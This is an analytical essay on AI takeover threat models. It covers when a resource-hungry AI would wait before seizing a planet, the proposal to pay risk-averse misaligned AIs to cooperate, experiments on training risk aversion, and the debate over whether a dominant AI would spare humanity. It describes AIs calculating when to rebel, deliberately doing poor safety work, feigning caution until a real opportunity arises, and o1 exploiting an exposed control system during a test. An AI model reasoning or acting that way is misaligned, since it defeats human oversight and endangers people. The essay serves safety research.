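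| Discount rate per year | To wait ten years | To give up the planet for good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any loss at all | 0.1 percentage points |
| 0.1% | 0.003 percentage points | 0.27 percentage points |
| 0.5% | 0.7 percentage points | 15 percentage points |
| 1% | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile |

If attacking now would lower the agent's chances by one percentage point, it waits as long as its discount rate is below about 0.53 per cent a year. It would give the planet up for good only at a rate below about 0.23 per cent. A perfectly patient agent waits if attacking early would lower its chances at all, provided that the planet will still be there later. If it thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of losing the planet in the meantime, it waits only if c, the reduction in its chances from attacking early, is above 5 per cent of L/F, or 0.005 percentage points.

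None of these waiting agents wants to protect the inhabitants. They take the planet in year ten, whether or not the probes will succeed. They would need a longer-lasting reason to spare it for longer, such as a continuing danger to something they valued more.

The result changes if the agent needs the planet's metal to build its probes. Suppose that investing the planet now would raise the chance of success by g, while the inhabitants' resistance would still lower it by c. If the agent is perfectly patient and could otherwise take the planet safely later, it should invest if

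g − c > L/F

When the prize is very large, L/F is close to zero, and the decision depends almost entirely on whether g is larger than c. Patience can then be a reason to start using local resources immediately. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) makes a similar point about efficiency: an improvement uses resources once but brings benefits for the rest of a system's life, so an agent gains most by making it early. Likewise, an agent gains most from a factory that can build more factories by building it early.

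A patient agent whose goal has almost no limit therefore has a strong interest in controlling resources later, and often in keeping its options open until then. It might dismantle the nearest planet at once, or leave it untouched until the danger has passed. Bostrom likewise made the threat conditional in the passage that Sharadin quotes, where he wrote that an agent calculating digits of pi would turn on people once it expected more digits from destroying them than from continuing to cooperate.

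## Whether an AI would settle for a modest sure payment

Until an AI is strong enough to be sure of winning, turning on people is a gamble. It might gain everything within reach, or people might stop it and leave it with nothing. Suppose people offer to pay the AI to work with them and let it spend the money on its own goals. If it accepts, it has a reason to spare the Earth for as long as it prefers the payments to the gamble.

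### The price of cooperation

Suppose a rebellion has a chance p of gaining a prize W and otherwise leaves the AI with nothing. An agent with linear utility values this gamble at pW, so a sure payment x outbids it only if

x > pW

If the agent had an even chance of gaining the affectable universe by rebelling, it would want a payment of more than half the universe. With one chance in a million, it would want about 20,000 galaxies. If it thinks the payment has only a probability q of arriving, the payment x must be more than pW/q, where p is the chance that rebellion succeeds and W is the affectable universe. An agent that gave its rebellion a 50 per cent chance and the payment a 51 per cent chance would want about 98 per cent of the universe. If it thought the rebellion more likely to succeed than the payment to arrive, even an offer of the whole universe would not be enough.

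Now suppose that the agent has exponential utility, with x in dollars:

u(x) = 1 − e^(−0.01x)

Since this utility has a ceiling of 1, a sure payment outbids an unlimited prize if

x > −100 × ln(1 − p)

An AI with a 90 per cent chance of success would settle for a sure $231, and one with a 99 per cent chance would settle for $461. Each tenfold cut in the chance of failure adds about $230 to the payment needed, so an AI with a one-in-a-million chance of failing would settle for $1,382.

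If the payment has a probability q of arriving, the condition becomes

x > 100 × ln(q/(q − p))

This has a solution only if q is greater than p. With q at 51 per cent and p at 50 per cent, the agent wants $394.

| Rebellion's chance of success | Linear utility: sure payment, as a share of the prize | Exponential utility: sure payment | Exponential utility: payment with a 95% chance of arriving |
|---|---|---|---|
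| 1% | 1% | $1.01 | $1.06 |
| 50% | 50% | $70 | $75 |
| 90% | 90% | $231 | $295 |
| 99% | 99% | $461 | No payment is enough |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | $691 | No payment is enough |

The payment could be a wage. An AI that discounts future pay at 10 per cent a year would value $394 now about as much as 10 cents a day for ever. If the AI writes 100 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, 10 cents a day is about a thousandth of what leading companies charge to use their best models.

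### The proposal to train AIs to be risk-averse

In June 2026 the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill proposed, in a report for the research organisation Forethought, that companies should train their AIs to be risk-averse in resources. The companies would still try to give the AIs good goals. If that failed and an AI turned out to want something like paperclips, its risk aversion would mean the companies could afford to buy its cooperation.

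The report recommends constant absolute risk aversion, which corresponds to exponential utility, partly because this utility has an upper limit and partly because getting richer does not make the AI more willing to take risks. It also makes training easier, because trainers can work out the right choice between two gambles without knowing how much the AI thinks it owns, or whether it counts money that goes to other copies of itself.

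Forethought also expects a clever AI to keep this attitude after thinking it over. Many risk-averse agents would turn down a single favourable bet but accept a hundred of them, since the gains and losses tend to even out. An AI that expected to face many such choices, or expected its copies to face them, might therefore decide to gamble. An exponential agent has no such reason. Suppose it can win $200 or lose $100 at even odds. The average of e^(−0.01 × gain) is 1.43, and the agent declines because this is more than 1. For n independent bets the average is 1.43ⁿ, which is also more than 1, so the agent declines the whole series.

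The degree of risk aversion does not have to be exactly right. An AI 10,000 times less risk-averse than the one in the table would want $3.94 million instead of $394, or about $1,000 a day, which a company could pay for work of superhuman quality. But an AI can also be too risk-averse. Suppose it can either cooperate for a 51 per cent chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of getting away with it. The AI in the table, whose utility function has a coefficient of 0.01, would cooperate, but one with a coefficient above about 0.07 would steal.

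The total cost also depends on whether copies of an AI care about each other's pay. Paying one copy is enough if each values the others' pay as much as its own, but every copy needs a wage if each cares only about its own. Forethought recommends paying them all, because the sums are small.

### Whether such an AI would still be useful

Much valuable work involves taking risks, which a very cautious AI might refuse to do. Forethought replies that the AI would be cautious only about its own resources, so an employer could design its pay to make it bold with other people's. Hedge funds already use bonuses in this way. Suppose an AI with the same exponential utility manages a client's money and receives, for a profit of y dollars,

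pay = −100 × ln(1 − y/2,000,000)

The AI earns $28.77 if the client's profit is $500,000 and $69.31 if it is $1 million. The utility of its pay is y/2,000,000, where y is the profit in dollars. Because this utility is proportional to the profit, the AI is indifferent between a sure $500,000 for the client and an even chance of $1 million, as a risk-neutral manager would be.

Diminishing marginal utility also need not make a rich AI lazy. Its utilities describe its choices between gambles, and they determine how hard it will work for another dollar only if it dislikes effort. People tend to work less for a dollar when they are rich because they dislike the effort, but developers may be able to avoid training that dislike into an AI.

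Payment could even make a misaligned AI (one with goals its developers did not intend) more useful. Such an AI has a reason to deliberately do poor work on anything that would make rebellion harder. Suppose solving a safety problem would cut its chance of a successful rebellion from 50 to 49 per cent. Forethought calculates that a linear agent would want almost 2 per cent of the universe in return for solving it, while the risk-averse agent in its example would want $1.99.

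A company could also pay an AI to reveal its real goals, perhaps by giving it some money and watching what it buys. If the AI bought paperclips, researchers could study it and test whether their methods detect such goals. The company could pay for other work too, such as finding security flaws, exposing secret signals between AIs and monitoring other systems.

Alignment research, which aims to give AIs the goals their developers intend, is harder to buy because people may not be able to tell good work from bad. An AI paid only when people like its plan can be expected to write one they will like. Forethought suggests promising part of the pay for later, once people can judge the work. If the AI expected to wait five years and discounted at 10 per cent a year, the $394 would have to rise to about $633. Companies could also examine a random sample of the work in depth, or have a second AI argue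 against it. These checks should deter a risk-averse AI more than a linear one, which would accept a high risk of exposure for a chance of gaining the galaxies. But a deferred bonus works only if someone eventually learns whether the research was good and is still around to pay.

The proposal works only if the rebellion has a real chance of failing. An AI that was more confident of victory than of being paid would refuse any offer. Forethought therefore hopes to make deals with weaker AIs, or with the same AI earlier in its training, when it cannot rule out that an apparent opportunity to take over is a test. These AIs could then help people align the more powerful systems that follow.

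### Whether the training carries over to high stakes

In practice, developers can train an AI only on small gambles, while a rebellion would be a gamble with far larger stakes. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested whether caution learned at low stakes carries over to high ones. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on choices with prizes of up to $100. They then offered it prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger and told it to treat the dollar figures as representing correspondingly vast resources. In each test, one option, labelled "cooperate" here, gave a higher chance of a modest payoff, and another gave a lower chance of an enormous one.

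| Training method | What it involves | How often the model chose to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Learning from worked risk-averse answers | About 70% |
| Tie training | The same, with some questions whose best options are equally good | About 70% |
| Direct preference optimisation | Learning from pairs of answers, one marked as better | 52% |
| Activation steering | Adjusting the model's internal activity as it answers | 39% |

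The researchers found similar effects in two other sizes of Qwen3 and in models from Google and Meta. The caution also partly carried over to choices about computing time, lives saved and a user's money. They trained a separate model to score answers, and it scored properly risk-averse reasoning higher than reasoning that was too bold or too timid in 99.6 per cent of comparisons. Recognising the right answer therefore seems much easier than giving it.

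Zhang and colleagues conclude that the caution is not yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe. Choosing not to rebel 70 per cent of the time is a large improvement on 2 per cent, but a model that made each choice independently at that rate would have less than a 3 per cent chance of getting through ten choices without rebelling.

Dhoot and colleagues tried a less direct method called character training. They wrote short "constitutions", lists of first-person statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and used them to train two Qwen and two Gemma models with 9 to 31 billion parameters. Each model answered 960 open-ended questions about decisions under uncertainty. Training moved the probabilities it gave to each word closer to those of a frozen copy of itself that had the constitution in its prompt. The researchers left out questions with a menu of options and numerical probabilities,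 so that the models would first see that format in the tests.

The researchers then varied the tests, for instance by describing probabilities in words or making the model act through a software tool. On the two Qwen models, the best constitutions produced the right choice in 90 and 95 per cent of these altered tests, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for the methods Zhang and colleagues had used. On the Gemma models, the older methods did as well or better. When the researchers removed the menu and let the models divide a budget freely, those trained by the older methods often staked all of it on the gamble, apparently because they had learned how to answer one kind of question more than an attitude to risk.

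In the constitution, statements about what the model is like worked better on all four models than rules for particular situations, and adding worked examples usually made the results worse. The Gemma models changed little until they had trained on about two million tokens.

The best version of Gemma-4-31B became too cautious. Dhoot and colleagues tested it on gambles only slightly better than the sure alternative. The intended agent would accept these gambles, but the model turned down every one without doing the calculation. Such caution could make an AI less useful and, in extreme cases, lead it to prefer a small safe theft to honest work.

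All four models also became more impatient for rewards, as measured by a standard questionnaire. This was the largest consistent side effect, while their answers about seeking power changed only slightly. More impatience might make an AI readier to accept a deal, but it would raise the price of research that people can judge only later. At a discount rate of 100 per cent a year, the payment due in five years would rise from $633 to about $12,600.

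None of these models had a reason to resist the training. An AI that already wanted galaxies and understood its situation could pretend to be cautious until it saw a real opportunity to get them. Forethought hopes that developers can make an AI cautious before it is capable of this, and cites an experiment in which GPT-4o learned to make risk-averse choices from 32 examples. The experiment shows that a model can learn this behaviour quickly, but it is weaker evidence about whether a more capable model would keep it when offered a real chance at a very large gain.

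### What current models choose

Without special training, AI models seem to be getting less cautious. In November 2026, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues offered models an even chance of a high or a low payoff, and varied the sure alternative until the models switched (*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, 2026). GPT-4.1 was indifferent between a sure 7.57 game tokens and a coin flip for 20 tokens or none. GPT-5.6 was indifferent at 9.49 tokens, which the researchers count as risk-neutral.

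They think newer models calculate the expected value and then choose accordingly. Most older models also calculated it correctly, but were more likely to choose differently because of details in the story. This trend makes it harder to secure an AI's cooperation with a modest sure payment, since a risk-neutral AI would require a larger one than a risk-averse AI would.

Some models become more cautious as the stakes rise. In one test, each gamble had even odds of paying 50 per cent more or 50 per cent less than its average. The table shows how far below that average each model valued the gamble. The last two rows show this gap for two theoretical agents, assuming they have no other money.

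| Model or agent | Average payoff of $10 | Average payoff of $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Logarithmic utility | 13% | 13% |
| Exponential utility, as in the proposal | 1% | 50% |

At $10 million, most of these models are much closer to the logarithmic agent than to the agent in the proposal. Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, so if the models were still close to the logarithmic agent at higher stakes, a large enough prize could still lead them to rebel.

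Claude Opus 5 was the main exception to the trend. In 13 realistic scenarios, such as choosing a crop or a pension fund, most models stayed close to the expected value, but Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six. In one scenario, it could choose between a guaranteed right to make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review and an even chance of getting 10 or 80. It took the 14, explaining that it did not value independence for its own sake and that human oversight could catch its mistakes. If that explanation is honest, the choice reflects its view of oversight and is very weak evidence of risk aversion.

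Its successor, Opus 5.5, refused to answer so often that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of the main comparison. Its refusals seem to have depended more on the wording of the question than on the decision itself. It refused the autonomy question 89 per cent of the time when the prompt described the gamble first, and 1 per cent when the sure option came first.

As with the tests of patience, these answers may not predict how models would act. Mikaelson and colleagues cite evidence that models' stated preferences do not correlate strongly with their behaviour as agents, and current models have little use for money. The benchmark used only even odds, so it does not show how models would treat a rebellion with a 1 per cent or a 99 per cent chance of success. The same doubts apply to the training experiments, where the models never received what they were offered.

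Using real money is one way to narrow the gap. Forethought proposes letting AIs choose between small lotteries during training and then spend what they win. A company could also pay an AI throughout its ordinary training, setting each payment so that the increase in utility matches the score the AI earns for its work. As the AI learned to get higher scores, it would also learn to maximise the intended utility function. Nobody has shown that this works in a large model, and even if it did, a choice involving a thousand dollars would still be very different from one involving a planet's resources.

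### When caution conflicts with good goals

Exponential utility has an upper limit but no lower limit, so severe losses can dominate an agent's choices. Forethought imagines an AI that wants blue paperclips and hates red ones. It would turn down a near-certain gain of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. An AI that cared about human welfare in this way might refuse to help with a very beneficial project because of a tiny added risk, or might even try to wipe people out to spare them a worse fate.

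Forethought accepts that companies should not combine this kind of risk aversion with a goal of simply maximising welfare. It fits better with an AI whose main goal is to follow instructions within certain limits, since for such an AI the worst outcomes are serious acts of disobedience. That advice is sensible for goals that developers choose, but the failsafe is meant for an AI that has ended up with a goal they did not choose, and developers cannot ensure that such a goal will combine safely with extreme caution.

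A related worry is that a fearful AI might take over to prevent a catastrophe. Forethought replies that such an AI values making a catastrophe less severe almost as much as preventing it, and that it could use its pay to do so. Suppose a catastrophe has a 20 per cent chance of happening, and a successful rebellion would prevent it. The rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of success, and the AI thinks it has a 51 per cent chance of getting its $394 if it cooperates.

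If the AI rebels, it faces a 10 per cent chance of the full catastrophe. Cooperating lowers that chance to 9.8 per cent but adds a 10.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe that the AI can soften with its pay. With $394, the softened catastrophe is about 51 times less bad in utility, so the added risk is only as bad as a 0.2 per cent chance of the full catastrophe, and the AI narrowly prefers to cooperate. At $350 it would rebel. The argument also assumes that the money can do some good after the catastrophe. It would not help if the catastrophe were the AI's own destruction or the loss of everything it could have influenced.

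### Rival offers and threats

If a small payment can steer an AI, a hostile government or another AI might try to steer it by offering more. But a risk-averse AI cares more about whether an offer is credible than about how large it is. If it thinks its developer's $394 has a 51 per cent chance of arriving and a rival's offer has a 50 per cent chance, the rival cannot outbid the developer even by offering the whole universe. Forethought expects developers to have the advantage, because they can build a record of paying and because any approach from a stranger might be a test.

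Threats are harder to deal with, because an agent whose utility has no lower bound can lose a great deal. Suppose an attacker threatens to cause something terrible unless the AI helps. The AI thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that the attacker will do it if the AI refuses, and a 1 per cent chance if it gives in. Its developers promise to repair the damage if it reports the threat. The AI expects the repair to fail 10 per cent of the time if it reports the threat, and 90 per cent if it helps the attacker. The chance of unrepaired damage is then 0.2 per cent if it refuses and reports the threat, and 0.9 per cent if it gives in, so it refuses.

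If the developers could not repair the damage in any case, the chances would become 2 per cent and 1 per cent, and the AI would give in. The attacker does not have to be very believable, as long as helping makes the disaster less likely. Developers could respond with threats of their own, but this would be a dangerous and perhaps cruel habit. Keeping the AI's deepest goals secret would help, because an attacker has to know what the AI fears. An AI with linear utility and nothing to lose would be less vulnerable to this kind of blackmail.

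### Whether an AI would believe the promise

Trust can matter more than the amount, because the AI has to think that payment is more likely than victory. Developers control almost everything an AI sees, so it can do little to check their promises. Developers and users also make many fake offers when they test models. If the payment is due years from now, society may have changed too much for anyone to honour the promise.

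Forethought mainly recommends that companies actually pay AIs, both during training and afterwards. The sums are small enough for an AI to see that keeping the promise costs the company almost nothing, and repeated payments would create a record. A company could also reserve one channel for genuine offers and publish its commitments in documents that are hard to forge. A charitable trust with a legal duty to meet reasonable requests from AIs would be a stronger guarantee, and a legal right for AIs to own property and make contracts would be stronger still.

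These measures seem likely to persuade an AI that thinks its rebellion has an even chance of succeeding. They may not persuade one that puts its chance at 99 per cent, because the risk that a change of management or a new law would end the payments might easily exceed 1 per cent. Raising the wage would not solve this, as the last column of the payment table shows.

### The loss of early warnings

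A linear AI might attempt a rebellion with only a 1 per cent chance of success. It would probably fail, and the failure could alert governments and developers while they could still act. A risk-averse AI with $800 in payments it could count on would wait, and rebel only if it thought its chance of success was above 99.97 per cent. Training AIs to be cautious could therefore lead to one successful rebellion instead of several clumsy attempts.

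Defenders of the proposal reply that waiting for a failed rebellion carries a real risk of a successful one. If people can pay an AI to reveal its goals, they can get similar evidence more safely, and anyone with access to the AI could repeat the experiment. People could also get useful safety research from the AI in the meantime.

A laboratory demonstration would probably alarm people less than an attempt to seize power. An AI cautious enough to avoid rebellion may also be too cautious to confess if it suspects that the offer is a trap. A company that discovered a model would take such a deal might retrain it until it no longer would. The retrained model could have better goals or just hide its bad ones better. Deals would be most valuable if companies used them to learn how an AI came to have the wrong goals, and did so before any AI could be nearly certain of seizing power.

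## What it would cost a dominant AI to leave the Earth alone

Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* uses "takeover" for an outcome in which misaligned AIs seize effectively all power, rather than getting it through deals that they mostly keep. People could no longer stop such an AI, and it would not need payment from them. Whether they lived would depend on what the AI had to give up for them to survive, and on whether it had any reason to give that up.

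### Why an indifferent AI would use the Earth too

Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argues that an AI with no interest in people would kill them all. In reply to the suggestion that an AI with the whole universe available would ignore the Earth and mine asteroids, he says, as in his paper with Benson-Tilsen, that it can use both. He adds that the living world is also a source of fuel.

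Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning all the life on a square metre of the Earth gives about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. If so, an AI that had enclosed the Sun would need only about 0.4 milliseconds to collect as much energy as burning all life on Earth would release. Burning it would therefore matter mainly at the start, when the AI had few solar collectors and could use the energy to grow faster and so reach more galaxies.

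The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives two more early uses for the planet, on a page called *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?* An AI could boil off the oceans to cool its computers and could turn the Earth's matter into probes.

Soares adds that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real rival to the first. He thinks it would be easier to take people apart than to watch them closely enough to prevent this. A reader replied that guarding each person with several superintelligences would take little energy compared with what the person's body needs. That seems right, so an AI that wanted people alive would not have to kill them for safety, but an indifferent AI has no reason to spend even that much energy on guarding them.

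### A gap in the collectors around the Sun

The best-known version of the argument concerns sunlight. An advanced AI might build a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors that captures nearly all of a star's light. Would it leave a gap so that some light still reached the Earth? In 2024, Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, worked out what this would cost. The Earth blocks a disc of area πr², where r is its radius, and the Sun's light spreads over a sphere of area 4πd², where d is the distance between them. The Earth's share is therefore

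πr²/4πd² = (r/2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or 4.5 parts in 10 billion. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, a businessman with $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he will not send $77 to a stranger for that reason alone. The book's website makes the same point with smaller expenses. Almost anyone could keep a pile of 41 stones at home or feed sugar to the nearest anthill, and hardly anyone does. Nor could people count on buying the light, since the AI could probably do more with it than they could.

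Yudkowsky also points out that keeping people alive would take much less than the Earth's present sunlight. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts. That is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output, or three hundredths of a cent on Arnault's scale, though growing food would take more. Whether an AI kept people alive would depend on whether it wanted them to live, even if the solar system were far smaller or larger than ours.

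Besides giving up some sunlight, the AI would have to keep a gap in its collectors aligned with the Earth. This would be hard, according to the website, because collectors closer to the Sun would orbit faster than the Earth does. The AI would also have to aim the collectors' infrared radiation away from the Earth. If they radiated evenly in all directions, the Earth would receive about as much heat from them as it now gets from the Sun, on top of the light coming through the gap.

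Over the long run, a dominant AI would lose almost nothing by leaving the Earth its sunlight. The Sun provides about 10⁻²⁰ of the starlight in the affectable universe, so the Earth's portion is less than 10⁻²⁹ of the total. Losing that much permanently is equivalent to setting out less than a trillionth of a second late. The AI would lose more by leaving a gap for the Earth's sunlight while it launches its probes. If the launch takes six hours of the Sun's output, a gap the size of the Earth adds about ten microseconds, in which the AI loses as much as 60,000 Earths. An AI with linear utility and no interest in people would close the gap to avoid a far smaller loss.

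Yudkowsky's argument requires at least one AI to want nearly all the sunlight. He gives a commercial reason to expect one. If an AI escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would count it as a failure and build another. He also cites a security test of o1, OpenAI's 2024 model. The program that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start, so the model scanned the network, found a control system the testers had left exposed, and used it to start a new copy of the program that printed the secret text. This shows persistence at a task with a definite end, which falls short of wanting unlimited energy. The commercial reason is more convincing, because it takes only one ambitious AI to enclose the Sun.

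### How much the AI would give up

In a reply to Soares, Christiano objected that the argument left out the quantities. He guessed that killing people would gain an AI between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion of its resources, mostly by letting it expand sooner. An AI that expanded as fast as possible would wreck the climate and kill many people as a by-product, which Christiano considered more important and easier to imagine than the loss of sunlight. Keeping the planet habitable might delay the AI by closer to a month than a year. If AI advanced as quickly as Soares and Yudkowsky expected, he thought the delay would be only hours or days, so the AI would give up even less by sparing people.

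Greenblatt similarly estimates a delay of less than a month. He thinks a delay of more than a year is very unlikely, and estimates that the AI would lose well under a billionth of its eventual resources. In the discussion under his post, he says an AI might keep people alive by growing at full speed until it had enough factories to build shelters, pausing if necessary while it moved people into them, and then continuing to grow. Leaving the Earth undamaged, and doing more of the building in space, should delay the AI by less than three years and probably less than one.

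These estimates are consistent with the rate at which galaxies move out of reach. The table shows the share of the affectable universe lost to each delay, at one part in 5 billion a year, and the equivalent number of galaxies.

| Estimate | Delay | Share lost | Galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, lowest | 2 days | 10⁻¹² | 0.02 |
| Greenblatt, people in shelters | Under 1 month | Under 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | Under 0.3 |
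| Greenblatt, undamaged Earth, probable limit | 1 year | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3 to 4 |
| Greenblatt, undamaged Earth, upper limit | 3 years | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9 to 12 |
| Christiano, highest | 5 years | 10⁻⁹ | 15 to 20 |

One of Greenblatt's readers accepted that the fraction was small but considered the loss large because it meant giving up many galaxies. Both descriptions are accurate, and whether the fraction or the number of galaxies matters to an AI depends on how it values people.

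An AI could give up less by scanning people's brains and running them as software, known as uploading. Greenblatt suggests that this might take about a trillionth of its resources. But the AI would still have to find and scan everyone before they died, so he doubts that uploading would save much time compared with building shelters. Once the AI had expanded, giving people a star to themselves would use up far less of its resources than the initial delay would.

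### What the two sides expect

Both sides agree that if AIs had effectively all power and no motive of any kind to keep people alive, everyone would die. Greenblatt writes that the deaths would probably be a by-product of industrial growth. Soares says his essay argues only for the conditional claim, and that whether an AI would care about people is a separate question. Both sides also agree that a takeover would be a disaster even if people survived, because humanity would lose control of its future.

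They disagree about how likely an AI is to have a slight preference for human survival, and about what that preference would achieve. Christiano thinks that preferences form messily, and that there are many ways an AI could come to care a little about the civilisation that created it. People spend money on preserving wild places, on fictional characters and on gods they doubt exist. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and he thinks most societies would pay much more than that for all sorts of causes. He put the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at around 50 per cent, and did not see how anyone could be confident that an AI would be indifferent to people.

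Yudkowsky anticipates the comparison with human generosity. If Arnault gave $77 each to causes chosen at random, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion of them, with many more possible causes left unfunded. Keeping people alive is unlikely to be among the funded causes unless there is a specific reason to include it. This reply is weaker if sparing the Earth takes a smaller share of the AI's resources, since Arnault could support a trillion causes at a trillionth of his fortune each. Yudkowsky also treats people as one possible cause among many, but an AI that has learned from human writing and worked for human users has had more to do with people than with an arbitrary cause such as making piles of stones.

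Greenblatt gave fuller estimates in September 2025. He thought there was an 85 per cent chance that an AI which took over would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, including motives that come from other powerful beings. He put the chance that such a motive would exist and be enough to keep them alive at about 70 per cent. After further adjustments, he estimated a 25 per cent chance that industrial expansion would kill a large fraction of people, including a 15 per cent chance that it would kill everyone.

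He then added two other causes of death. An AI might want to kill people or change them beyond recognition, and it might kill many of them to win. Overall, he estimated a 25 per cent chance of extinction given a takeover. If humanity survived, he expected about 35 per cent of people to die, so averaged across all cases, he expected about 50 per cent to die.

In the later discussion, Greenblatt became somewhat more pessimistic. He raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity to about 35 per cent, and of the chance of something effectively like extinction to about 25 per cent. He thought there was only a 35 per cent chance that an AI would itself care enough to spend more than one part in 10 billion of its resources on keeping people alive. He placed more of his hope in trade with other powerful beings.

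John Clark Levin, responding to Greenblatt in 2026, expected about 89 per cent of people to die if AIs took over. He argued that either few people or nearly everyone would die, much as most airliner accidents kill nobody but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. One of his reasons is that people would fight rather than wait quietly while the oceans boiled, and would either defeat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them.

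That is a good reason to expect many deaths while an AI is still winning power. It is less persuasive once an AI has effectively all the power, because the AI could then contain the resistance with little effort if it had any wish to. Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would calculate so carefully. He says that when current models defy people, they have usually lapsed into something like a delusional or malicious character. If that continued, we could predict little about what the AI would do from what it would lose by sparing the Earth.

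None of these percentages comes from a testable model. They are useful mainly for showing that the disagreement is about the AI's motives. Everyone who has estimated the fraction of available resources that the AI would give up by leaving the Earth alone finds that it is very small.

### A fixed share or a fixed amount

Suppose an AI cares about people a little and has linear utility in everything else. Let R be all the resources within its reach, and let δ be the share it would lose by sparing people. If their survival is worth a fixed amount of resources a, the AI spares them when

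a > δR

If their survival is instead worth a fixed share c of whatever the AI could have, it spares them when cR > δR, or in other words when

c > δ

In the second case, the size of the universe cancels out. A month's delay makes δ, the fraction of resources lost, about one part in 60 billion, so an AI that valued human survival at a billionth of its resources would accept a delay of up to 60 months. In the first case, the loss grows with the size of the universe, and to accept a month's delay the AI would have to value human survival more than about a third of a galaxy, or at least 17 billion stars.

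A commenter on Greenblatt's post imagined an AI that loses one unit of utility for each living person it kills and gains 1,000 units for each star it can use. For this AI, killing eight billion people would be as bad as losing eight million stars. Even on the lowest count, more than 6,000 stars move out of reach every second, so the AI would accept a delay of about 20 minutes to keep people alive, but would kill them if saving them took a month. The commenter concluded that it would slow its expansion to save people, because they are worth much more to it than the solar system and much less than everything it can reach. That comparison leaves out the stars lost during the delay.

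If an AI knows exactly what it can reach, valuing human survival at a fixed amount is the same as valuing it at a fixed share of the total. For example, 20 galaxies is a billionth of 20 billion galaxies. The two preferences lead to different choices when the AI learns something new, such as that it can get a thousand times as much from every galaxy as it had thought. An AI that values human survival at a fixed share will still accept a delay of up to five years for people's sake, while one that values it at a fixed amount will now accept at most two days.

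The shape of utility can produce a fixed share without any special rule. If the AI's utility is the logarithm of its resources, plus b if people survive, it spares them when

b > −ln(1 − δ) ≈ δ

and R again drops out. If its utility has a ceiling that it is sure to reach anyway, a month's delay costs it nothing, and the slightest preference for human survival is enough.

The exchange under Greenblatt's post was about which kind of caring is more natural. One reader accused him of a fallacy, arguing that someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than giving apples 1 per cent of the pantry, unless they like variety or get tired of peaches. Similarly, an AI that slightly liked having people around would still prefer the extra galaxy. The reader thought Greenblatt must be assuming diminishing returns without saying so.

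Greenblatt replied that he was not. By slight caring he meant being willing to give up a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources in the decisions that actually arise, and to keep giving up that fraction after learning that one was much richer. He thinks people often care in this way, and that even fairly utilitarian people probably would not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The reader answered that this reflects how badly people grasp large numbers, and that a superintelligence with the same weakness would be worse at many other things.

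Greenblatt conceded in the exchange that an AI that cares purely about how matter ends up arranged would not care at all about keeping people alive, since it has no reason to favour whoever was using the matter first. A paperclip maximiser with linear utility is such an AI. A utility function over whole histories could include a penalty for killing, but if everything else is linear, the penalty is a fixed amount, as in the example with the stars. So the reader seems right about the linear maximiser, though Greenblatt also seems right that a real AI might not be one.

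Another reader pointed out that even fixed shares might not be enough, because an AI could care a little about a huge number of things and give each a similar share. With equal shares, the share for people would cover a month's delay only if there were fewer than about 60 billion such causes. Alternatively, the AI might decide separately how best to use each block of resources. People could then get nothing, even if spending a block on them were always a good use of it, because another use might always be better.

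The reader who brought up the peaches also doubted that a weak preference would survive a long plan. Suppose an AI chooses somewhat randomly, usually picking what it likes best. It might choose to preserve the Earth if it had to decide only once. But if preserving the Earth took 100 separate decisions, and the AI had a 90 per cent chance of keeping to the plan each time, its chance of finishing would be less than 1 in 30,000. This would not apply to an AI that could decide once and build something to carry out the decision.

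### What a slight preference would preserve

Yudkowsky and Soares also object, on another page of their book's website, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, that most ways of caring slightly about people would not give people a good life, or any life. Suppose an AI spends a billionth of its resources on "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish within an energy budget, and humanity would end once someone wished for that. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for ever. Or it might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that are the most numerous animals.

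They also expect the AI's other preferences to distort any preference for preserving humanity. People who love nature might still want to get rid of the parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might likewise want to change it. Soares considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something rather like humans, but he would count replacing people with improved copies as killing them.

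Greenblatt thinks a wider range of motives could lead an AI to leave people alone. An AI that cared about what people want could recognise that they regard some kinds of help as no better than death, and avoid those kinds. He thinks it reasonably plausible that humans who met aliens would respect their wish to go on living on their own planet.

A reader offered the harder case of a planet whose inhabitants believe that the best possible future is one in which a machine turns them all, including their children, into paperclips. Many humans would want to step in, by force if necessary, and the inhabitants would object. So caring about others does not always mean letting them have what they want. But the case is extreme, because most of what people want is not so repugnant to others. An AI would have less reason to interfere with people who mainly wanted to stay alive.

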